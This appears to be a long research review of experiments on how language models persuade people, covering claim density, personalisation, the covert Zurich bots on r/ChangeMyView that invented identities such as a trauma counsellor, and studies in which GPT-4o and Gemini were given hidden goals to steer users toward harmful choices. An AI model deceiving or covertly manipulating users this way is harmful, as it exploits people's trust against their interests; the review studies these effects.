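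The reward model helped commercial systems much less, adding 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8. This may be because their drafts are more alike, which leaves the reward model little to choose between. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method understates the potential of such training, because all the drafts followed the same instruction. Choosing between drafts that take different approaches, such as a statistic and a story, might increase persuasion more.

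Claim density explains only a small part of this improvement. The reward model led the Llama models to make about 1.2 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add less than half a point, but the researchers measured a gain of 2.3 points. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, such as better evidence or replies that met the participant's objection. Across all combinations of model, instruction and training, however, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models.

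Model size had a smaller effect. A model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive. The comparison is clearest among open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training, where the smallest moved opinion by 1.2 points and the largest, trained with about 5,000 times as much computation, moved it by 8.7. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

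The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the March 2025 one, reached only 8.6 points. Across all the conditions in which the researchers tested both versions, the newer one averaged 3.5 points more. That is slightly more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation, so the likely cause is changes in OpenAI's post-training. This is an inference from outside estimates, because OpenAI does not disclose its methods or model sizes. When told to use information, the newer version made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

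To estimate the combined effect of all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, based on the persuading model, its training and its instruction. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Among participants who had started out disagreeing, the figure was 26.1 points. The persuading model made an average of 22.5 claims in each, four times the usual number.

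### Do later training stages add anything?

Supervised fine-tuning looks more useful in a smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already modified to refuse fewer requests, and trained it in three stages. They first trained it on text from conspiracy websites, which overcame its remaining refusals, and then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments for the same claim, pushing the model towards the one that had changed readers' minds more.

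The 835 American participants read short texts on ten issues, including whether to keep the penny and whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Some read neutral texts, and others read texts by GPT-4 or by the Llama model after one of its three training stages. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation, the final stage, added only 0.03. With about 175 people in each of the two groups compared, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way, so the final stage could have had no effect or almost as much as the one before it. Both stages also used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn.

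The fine-tuning results may differ because the models had different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already hold a good conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned one that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites. Examples of clear argument might have repaired that model's writing as much as they taught it to persuade. In the October study, GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than the neutral texts did, even though it had instructions to persuade and personal details about each reader. This conflicts with several larger experiments and raises doubts about how well the set-up detected persuasion. The study was not preregistered, so its evidence on training is much weaker than that of the 2025 experiments.

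### What a large number of claims does to a listener

Even if more claims make a persuader more effective, the experiments do not show why. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons.

Each claim might add to the persuasive effect, but later claims seem to add less than earlier ones. If every claim added 0.3 points, making 25 fewer claims would have reduced the throttled AI's effect by 7.5 points, but the reduction was 4.2. This comparison is loose because the 0.3 figure comes from older models.

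Alternatively, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about. A father worried about money could ignore ten claims about carbon emissions and change his mind when he hears about heating bills. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being the right one for him, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. This would explain why each additional claim adds less. But if finding the right argument were so important, telling the model in advance why the listener holds his view should help a great deal. In the 2025 study, giving models this kind of personal information added less than half a point on average.

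The number of claims could also work as a cue, since people may assume that long messages are strong ones. The total number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, but this is weak support because people who weighed every claim carefully but couldn't spot the false ones would produce the same pattern. On the two-route theory, opinions based on cues should also fade faster, but the share of the AI's effect that lasted was at least as large as the share for human persuaders.

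An experiment could add true but irrelevant facts to an argument to test whether people are persuaded by the number of facts or by their content. If twenty facts about the history of a railway made people more favourable to its nationalisation, the number alone would be persuading them. If only relevant facts had an effect, people would have to be considering the content.

Claim density also explains changed opinions better than changed behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. In their own charity experiment, the AI's largest advantage in participants' ratings was 15 points for helping them make a specific plan to give, compared with 10 points for explaining what a donation would achieve. In UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 made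 more arguments than the human persuaders, but much of its success came from practical help such as recommending vegan brands, which may be more useful to someone half convinced than another fact about farming.

### Confident and complicated language

A model's messages differ from a person's in style as well as length. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues counted "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally" that express absolute certainty, and hedges such as "maybe". Claude used more maximizers and fewer hedges than the human persuaders did.

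The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It multiplies the treatment's effect on that step by the strength of the link between the step and the outcome. Claude's density of maximizers was 0.15 units higher than people's, and each additional unit went with a 10.4-point increase in how often quiz takers gave the answer the persuader wanted. The estimated contribution is therefore

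0.15 × 10.4 ≈ 1.6 points,

or about a fifth of Claude's lead of 7.6 points. Hedges made no detectable difference.

When Liu and colleagues analysed five features of the text together, only maximizers appeared to account for a significant part of the lead. Length could still be an explanation, because the estimated contribution of word count was larger, at 4.8 points, though so imprecise (−1.4 to 10.9) that it could have been zero. Maximizers may also stand in for an unmeasured feature of Claude's writing. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

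In the 2026 experiments, confident wording explained none of the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. The two findings could both be right because the tasks were so different. Someone who doesn't know the name of Darwin's ship can judge little except how sure the persuader sounds, while a discussion of tax policy gives them much more to judge.

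Models also write more complex prose than people. On a standard readability formula, Claude's quiz messages scored at an American eighth-grade level, while the human ones scored between third and fourth grade. In 2024, Carrasco-Farré found a similar difference in written arguments. He also found a difference in moral language, which models used more deeply than people, according to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026). Difficult words might make a writer seem expert, and the UBC researchers suspect they did so for GPT-4, which favoured longer words such as "longevity" and "investment".

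However, Carrasco-Farré reports that the models were only as persuasive as humans. They used more complex and more moral language without being more persuasive, so these features are unlikely to be the main source of the models' advantage in later studies. The 2025 experiments add a reason to doubt moral language, since models told to appeal to people's values were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy. An experiment that presented the same claims in plain and in complicated prose would help, because length, vocabulary and information tend to increase together in a model's ordinary output.

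### Arguing back

These explanations all concern what the model writes, but *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on how the listener responds. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant had said first. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

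Language models seem to persuade because people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many thought that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. When a friend says that evening runs are better, it is natural to object, partly to change her mind. People who don't expect to change a chatbot's mind may not object, and so give themselves fewer reasons to keep their own view.

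This could account for part of the throttling result. Participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like than the ordinary one. They may have argued with it more because it seemed more like a person, in which case some of the 4.2-point loss would be unrelated to claims. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections. But Tomaino's finding cannot explain why some instructions worked better than others in the 2025 study, because the persuader was an AI under every instruction.

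Rogiers and colleagues, however, cite a study in which people generally rated the same arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI, especially on subjects that call for expertise. But people can rate an argument as weak and still be influenced by it, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such labels do not reduce a message's actual effect. Tomaino's mechanism would also have little effect on readers of a labelled message, because they have nobody to argue with. It should matter most in conversations about small everyday choices, like the ones he studied, where people are least inclined to argue with a machine.

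## Tailoring arguments to the individual

The largest experiments so far have found that arguments written for one person persuade little better than arguments written for anyone, and sometimes worse. There was reason to expect a larger benefit. If a language model persuades partly by making so many claims that one is likely to matter to the listener, it should persuade better when it knows in advance which one matters. Political campaigns already try to tailor their messages in this way, a practice called microtargeting, and language models make it much cheaper.

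### What a persuader needs to know

Suppose a council wants residents to support a new bus lane. A model with demographic data, such as age, education or party, could tell a 75-year-old that the lane would make trips to the hospital easier. Campaigns can find much of this information in voter databases. A psychological profile, which describes how someone tends to think and feel, is harder to get. It often uses the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and normally requires a questionnaire, although software can also estimate traits from Facebook likes or Reddit posts. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) considers a system that infers personality from the texts people read and writes political ads to suit it.

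A resident might also explain why she opposes the bus lane. If she runs a shop and fears losing the parking outside, the model can talk about parking and leave out the hospital. This takes one question and an honest answer, though the model can also pick up the same information during a conversation, with no data beforehand. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines a more intrusive version, in which a model adapts to the user's physiological signals without telling the user. Everyday chatbots combine several of these sources. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) note in *Personalized to Persuade* that ChatGPT and Claude store information about a user's background and tailor their answers to it.

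### Debating GPT-4

The best-known evidence that personal data help a model persuade comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans for 600 short online debates, some against GPT-4 and some against another participant. The software chose one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear uniforms, and assigned each participant a side. Both sides had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

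In half the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4's prompt included an instruction to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without it (95% interval 26.0 to 160.7). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the chance itself rises by less than 81.2%. For example, if 30% of the people who debated a human finished at or above a certain level of agreement, their odds would be 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. Raising these by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people.

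The study's other headline figure, 64.4%, expresses the same result differently. If one compares a debate against personalised GPT-4 with a debate against a human, and ignores cases where the two were equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

A figure of 50% would mean no difference. The 64% figure does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64% of its opponents. In every other condition, participants tended to move away from their opponent's position and towards the side they had been told to defend. Part of GPT-4's advantage may therefore be that participants moved less towards their assigned side.

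Both figures compare a model that had personal data with humans who had none, so they combine the effect of the data with the effect of the model itself. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were only 21.9% higher than a human's, or about 55% on the second measure. That difference could easily be chance (interval −16.2 to 77.3). Human debaters who received the data did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read it and work it into an argument.

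Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data isolates the effect of personalisation. The odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) traced that result to a calculation error and corrected the value to P = 0.07. They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation adds an advantage. With about 150 debates in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a large gain from none.

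### Larger tests on political opinions

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some messages were generic. Others drew on up to nine of the ten facts the participant had given, including occupation, religion and party. A third set was tailored to the wrong facts, to test whether accuracy mattered. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

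| Issue | Generic message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. They did better only on digital privacy, but the wrongly tailored messages did equally well there, so the facts about the reader can't have been the reason. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't clearly help either. Each additional fact was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

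Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may work well for almost everybody. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what particular groups believe, or stereotyped them. A Democrat who disagrees with most of her party about NATO might find a message written for the typical Democrat less convincing than one written for a general audience.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared generic and tailored messages from GPT-4 in two experiments on immigration and politics in schools, each with over 1,800 Americans. Both kinds of message moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could not reliably detect differences much smaller than about two points, so tailoring may still have a modest benefit.

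The 2025 study of British politics by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to detect an effect of personalisation. It tested three methods: giving models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, fine-tuning models on conversations that included such information along with nine demographic and political facts, and training a reward model to use all of it when choosing replies. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points without it, a gain of about a twentieth. This is the most precise estimate available, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

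### Personality and charity

Results look more favourable when models tailor messages to the reader's personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. The researchers asked OpenAI's models for messages such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", then tested whether extraverts preferred it. Other messages appealed to political ideology or to moral values such as loyalty and fairness. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

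Most of these studies compared a message that suited the participant with one that suited somebody else, and only the last used a generic message for comparison. Its researchers used ChatGPT to write ads for 297 people, each tailored to the person's most distinctive trait in a personality test taken months earlier. Those who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. For Nike trainers, the difference was about $5 and could have been due to chance. A holiday probably offers more to tailor, since an ad can present the same city as a place for museums or for nightclubs. But nobody in the study bought a trip, and people may rate an ad as persuasive without being persuaded by it.

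Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, measured actual donations in two experiments with about 650 Americans each. Participants read six short appeals from cancer charities and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. People had written half of the appeals and GPT-4.5 the other half. Some appeals were generic, some suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person with a contrasting profile.

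In the first experiment, correctly tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, a correctly tailored appeal received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic one, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. That gain is weak evidence about GPT-4.5, because the researchers reused its appeals from the first experiment. Only the participants and the human-written appeals had changed. The new writers addressed people like themselves, whereas the earlier ones had written for all sorts of readers. In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's correctly tailored appeals no more persuasive than its generic ones. They rated its wrongly tailored appeals lower than both.

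### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an audience are parents. An argument about cost moves parents by 8 points and everyone else by 7, while an argument about pollution moves parents by 6 and everyone else by 7.5. Sending each group its better argument gives an average effect of 7.75 points, and sending each its worse one gives 6.5. In a study that compares these two averages, tailoring appears to add 1.25 points. But sending everyone the cost argument would give 7.5, so tailoring adds only 0.25 points over the best single argument.

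The same example shows why even perfect tailoring may achieve little. Tailoring is worthwhile only if people respond very differently to the same argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain they found as evidence that, on political issues, people mostly don't.

A study can be even more misleading if no participants receive untailored arguments. Yazan and colleagues describe experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots tailored their political arguments to what participants had told them. After the first three experiments, an analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth included a group that received untailored answers, and there was no significant difference between the groups.

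The quality of the data is more contested. The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographics when they needed rich psychological information. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answered that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have these data but seldom have personality scores. They added that they had measured changes in attitude directly. Both sides agree that better data might help, but the British study included some of the most relevant information available, people's own reasons for their views, and the gain was still small.

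More data about a person can also make the writing worse. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a full personality profile, it wrote a sentence for each trait instead of an ad for one person, so they switched to giving it a single trait.

Format may also explain why personal data seemed to help more in the debates than in the British conversations. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so choosing the right argument was important. Its opponents were also defending sides they had not chosen, so their arguments were a poor guide to what they thought. In an ordinary conversation, people's objections provide some of the same information as personal data, and a model that makes twenty claims may happen to include the one that matters to the listener, such as parking for the shopkeeper. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and short messages have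 not consistently benefited from tailoring either.

Tailoring may also have changed the presentation of messages when it needed to change their arguments. Argyle and colleagues found that their generic and tailored messages differed in presentation but made largely the same core arguments. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's debates with and without personal data, and suspect that it raised different issues when it had the data. If so, a model's choice of argument would matter more than how it presents the argument.

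An experiment by Yazan and colleagues fits this idea. Their 407 participants read about a fictional flood barrier and experts' advice to set aside money for its risks, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Everyone received the same counterarguments, but the assistant told some participants that it would explain the arguments through their work, studies or hobbies. This version was less persuasive than a plain, neutral one. An accountant who asks about flood sensors may not want an analogy with auditing, and announcing the tailoring may have made it seem contrived.

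### When personalisation would be a danger of its own

Personalisation adds to the danger of a persuasive model only if tailored arguments persuade people more than the same model's best generic argument. Testing this would need a randomised comparison, with messages of equal length, that measures what people believe or do, because ratings can mislead. *Sensed but Not Told* cites recent experiments in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

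The gain would also have to survive mistakes in the data. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, wrongly tailored messages did 3.1 points worse than generic ones. If correct tailoring gains 0.43 points, as in the British study, and incorrect tailoring loses 3.1, the persuader comes out ahead only if its information is right in more than

3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 0.43) ≈ 88%

of cases. This is a rough figure that combines two quite different experiments, but a campaign that guesses people's traits from their online activity could easily fall short of it. Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers with unreliable data to send generic appeals.

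A half-point gain could still matter in a close election if a campaign reached millions of people, although the 8.5 points from the untailored conversation would matter far more. The most important untested case is a chatbot that has talked to someone for months and has a record of their worries, debts and quarrels. A fair test would have the chatbot argue about one issue with its regular users, with access to that record for a random half of them. If the record added several points, personal data would be a danger in its own right, and limiting what a chatbot may remember would make it less persuasive, which limiting demographic targeting apparently would not do.

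## Exploiting cognitive biases

A persuader could exploit cognitive biases without personal data, because nearly everyone shares them. To test whether language models persuade people this way, researchers can label the wording of a model's arguments to see whether they contain bias triggers, features likely to set off a bias in the reader. They can separately measure whether people make worse choices after talking to a model. Whether the triggers caused the worse choices is a third question, which neither result answers. Answering it requires an experiment that changes the triggers and as little else as possible.

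### The Reddit experiment

Some of the best-known evidence on wording comes from an experiment on people who did not know they were taking part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView from accounts that looked like those of ordinary people. On this Reddit forum, which had 3.8 million users according to Ho (2025), people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

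*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. For each post, the models wrote 16 possible replies. Another model compared these in a tournament, and the software posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. According to public disclosures, the researchers also told the models not to prioritize ethical concerns.

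The accounts used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it. They argued that disclosing that an AI had written the comments would have made the study impossible, and said they had checked each comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful.

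The moderators did not accept this, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anybody. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university's ethics commission replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university promised to review how it assesses such projects, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported.

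Other researchers were mostly hostile to the experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote on Bluesky that it was among the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical but defend experiments conducted openly.

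The episode produced little usable evidence on persuasion. Each account reportedly won 6 to 12 deltas, but the comments that Reddit later let the moderators release don't show which model or version wrote them, so nobody can use them to check whether the personalised ones won more. Some users also asked how the researchers knew that the people awarding deltas were not bots.

### What the comments contained

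The released comments show how models argue when they pose as people and have few restraints. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label all 1,532 comments for eight biases.

| Bias | What counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Using a vivid or recent case as evidence of how common something is | 43.8% |
| Representativeness | Judging how likely something is by its resemblance to a typical case | 40.5% |
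| Attribute substitution | Answering an easier question in place of a hard one | 40.4% |
| Illusion of validity | Unjustified certainty about a cause or a prediction | 27.2% |
| Confirmation bias | Suppressing or dismissing contrary evidence | 24.4% |
| Law of small numbers | Drawing a general rule from a few cases | 20.4% |
| Affect heuristic | Letting emotion replace analysis | 19.8% |
| Base-rate neglect | Ignoring known overall frequencies | 1.4% |

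One comment accused a poster of wanting an "intellectual aristocracy". Its supposed author claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts. Its labels include availability and representativeness. Memories of a few construction workers, who never existed, seem to support a claim about what ordinary voters understand.

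These labels describe the reasoning in a comment, which may differ from the reasoning it prompts in a reader. The difference is largest for confirmation bias. Comments on this forum argue against what the poster believes, so they can hardly have worked by confirming that belief. The 24.4% of comments with this label dismissed contrary evidence, which is a flaw in an argument whether or not it misleads a reader. Jaidka and Ahmed present confirmation bias as one of the most prevalent biases, although it ranks fifth of the eight in their own count.

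The percentages also can't establish whether the bots relied on biases more than people do, because Jaidka and Ahmed coded no human comments from the same threads. For rhetoric, they could at least draw on earlier studies of the forum, in which most human comments made no claim to authority, whereas three-quarters of the bots' comments cited outside sources such as laws or research. There is no such baseline for the biases. People often use anecdotes when arguing online, so the bots' 43.8% could be higher or lower than the human rate.

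Deception is probably the clearest abuse in these comments. The model adopted an identity in 42.9% of them and claimed authority from experience in 64.7%. A reader who gives extra weight to a trauma counsellor's account of what helps patients is reasoning sensibly, but the model had invented both the counsellor and the patients. Even a reader without cognitive biases could have been deceived this way.

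### Persuasion without instructions

The Zurich researchers set out to change people's minds, whereas *Spontaneous Persuasion*, published in April 2026, audited what models do when nobody asks them to persuade. Its researchers turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and topics that people wanted explained simply. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using a language model to play the user. In a control condition, they told the models to be persuasive.

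Without that instruction, all but three of the 7,657 labelled replies contained at least one of 40 persuasive techniques, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

The near-100% figure reflects the breadth of the list more than the models' behaviour. The most common technique on it was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. A model makes a logical appeal when it concludes from a plant's yellow leaves that the owner waters it too much. The models' replies also tended to be long, which gives them more room for at least one technique. Akbulut and colleagues used a much narrower list of eight manipulative techniques and found at least one in only 1.9% of replies when a model's sole task was to help simulated people make a decision.

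Framing, which appeared in 34.3% of the models' replies, is closer to a bias trigger, because presenting the same facts differently can change what people choose. The human comments used more negative emotion and more testimony from ordinary people, and only humans made threats. On everyday questions, the models' replies looked less like attempts to exploit biases than the average popular Reddit comment did. The researchers connect this with the two-route theory and place the models on the central route. But the wording of a reply cannot show which route a reader takes, since a reader may be impressed by the look of a logical argument without following it.

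When instructed to be persuasive, the models used framing more often (up 18.4 percentage points) and encouraged people to reflect on the question less often (down 17.6 points, to 3.7% of replies).

### Choosing the worse option

To test whether people act against their interests, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, wrote six decisions in which some options were worse than others. Three were about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and three were about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each of the 233 participants considered one set of three, playing a user with stated needs.

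Every problem came with four options. The best tracker met the user's needs within budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that probably did not exist, one that cost too much and had needless features, and one with a low price but a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. For the emotional problems, the best option was dealing actively with the situation, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

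Participants rated the options from 1 to 10, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. Some talked to a neutral version instructed to help them, and others to a version with the hidden goal of promoting one harmful option. A third version had the same goal and a list of 11 established manipulation tactics, including false urgency and guilt. The table shows how often participants' top choice changed for the worse or for the better.

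| Version of GPT-4o | Worse, purchases | Worse, emotional problems | Better, purchases | Better, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% as the first two figures for purchases. The lower figures are probably correct, because they match the paper's detailed results, where the four possible outcomes in each group add up to 100%. The conclusion is the same with either set.

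Changes for the worse include moves from one harmful option to another, so the final choices are a useful check. About half of the purchase decisions ended on a harmful option after a conversation with the neutral version, compared with about 85% after a conversation with either manipulative version.

Some of that gap comes from help the manipulative versions did not give. For purchases, the neutral version raised the average rating of the best option from 6.2 to 7.2, while the version with only a hidden goal lowered it from 6.4 to 5.8. Compared with no conversation, the loss was therefore 0.6 points, and the rest of the gap was missing advice. But the rating of the harmful option being promoted rose by 1.5 points with the hidden goal and by only 0.2 with the neutral version, so the manipulative version clearly did push people toward it.

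Adding the list of tactics had no detectable effect. But with 114 purchase decisions in each manipulative group, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points either way, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The version without the list was also designed to manipulate. It had a profile of the participant's personality and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The experiment therefore compared textbook tactics with those GPT-4o came up with by itself.

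Sabour and colleagues report tactic counts only for the version with the list. Its most common tactic was describing how good the promoted choice would feel, which accounted for 29.8% of replies about purchases and 45.8% of replies about emotional problems. For purchases, the second most common was diverting attention from a drawback, at 23.1%. It mostly avoided crude pressure, with false urgency and invented evidence each making up less than 4% of replies in both settings.

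Few participants seem to have realised they were being manipulated. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the version with only a hidden goal called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Among those whose version also had the tactics, 79% called it helpful and 29% mentioned an ulterior motive, so textbook tactics may be easier to spot, though the difference could be due to chance. These remarks were unprompted, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. Spotting manipulation may not be enough to resist it, which is why the experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026) measures detection and resistance separately.

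The study offers little evidence that certain people are especially vulnerable. Sabour and colleagues looked for links between changed choices and 27 measures of people's background, personality and state of mind, in each of the two settings. At the usual 5% threshold, 54 tests would produce about

54 × 0.05 = 2.7

significant results by chance. They found two, one of which linked low self-esteem to worse purchases.

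The bigger weakness is that participants had nothing to lose. Someone who accepts an assistant's choice of tracker for an imaginary user might be much more careful when spending £100 of her own. Larger studies are now using more ordinary conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes one with 1,035 British and American participants, in which each hidden incentive had a harmful version, such as commercial influence, and a version that served the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites evidence that assistants with hidden incentives can change beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term.

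### More manipulation, little more persuasion

If models persuade mainly through manipulative techniques, a model that uses them more should persuade more. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. They either read one-sided cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had the covert goal of moving them towards one side.

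With "explicit steering", the model had the goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. With "non-explicit steering", it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or make up information. A second model then checked the replies for eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming an out-group, social pressure, false promises, false urgency, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and sowing doubt about the user's own perception.

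The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it, so the model sometimes used manipulation even when given only a goal. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side switched to the side argued for on the cards or by the model.

| Subject | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
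|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, more than three times as much manipulation went with about 3.6 points more persuasion, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough calculation suggests how little the techniques contributed. Suppose that every reply containing one had the same effect and that the two versions differed in no other way. An increase of 21.5 points in manipulative replies then bought 3.6 points of persuasion, so the 8.8% of manipulative replies in the milder version would have contributed about

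8.8 × (3.6 ÷ 21.5) ≈ 1.5 points.

That version beat the cards by about 14 points. Even at the top of the margin of error, where the difference between the versions would be nearly 10 points, the techniques would account for about 4 of the 14. The rest must come from something else, such as the information the model gave or the chance to ask it questions.

The instruction to manipulate may still have helped a little. Akbulut and colleagues measured four outcomes on each topic: strengthened beliefs, reversed beliefs, a commitment such as signing a petition, and a decision about real money. Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering (the hidden goal alone) in three of the 12 comparisons. The other nine showed no clear difference, though the estimates either favoured explicit steering or were level. Decisions about money changed less than opinions. When participants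 could stake a bonus on their investment plan, 62% did so after explicit steering, 60% after non-explicit steering and 52% after reading the cards.

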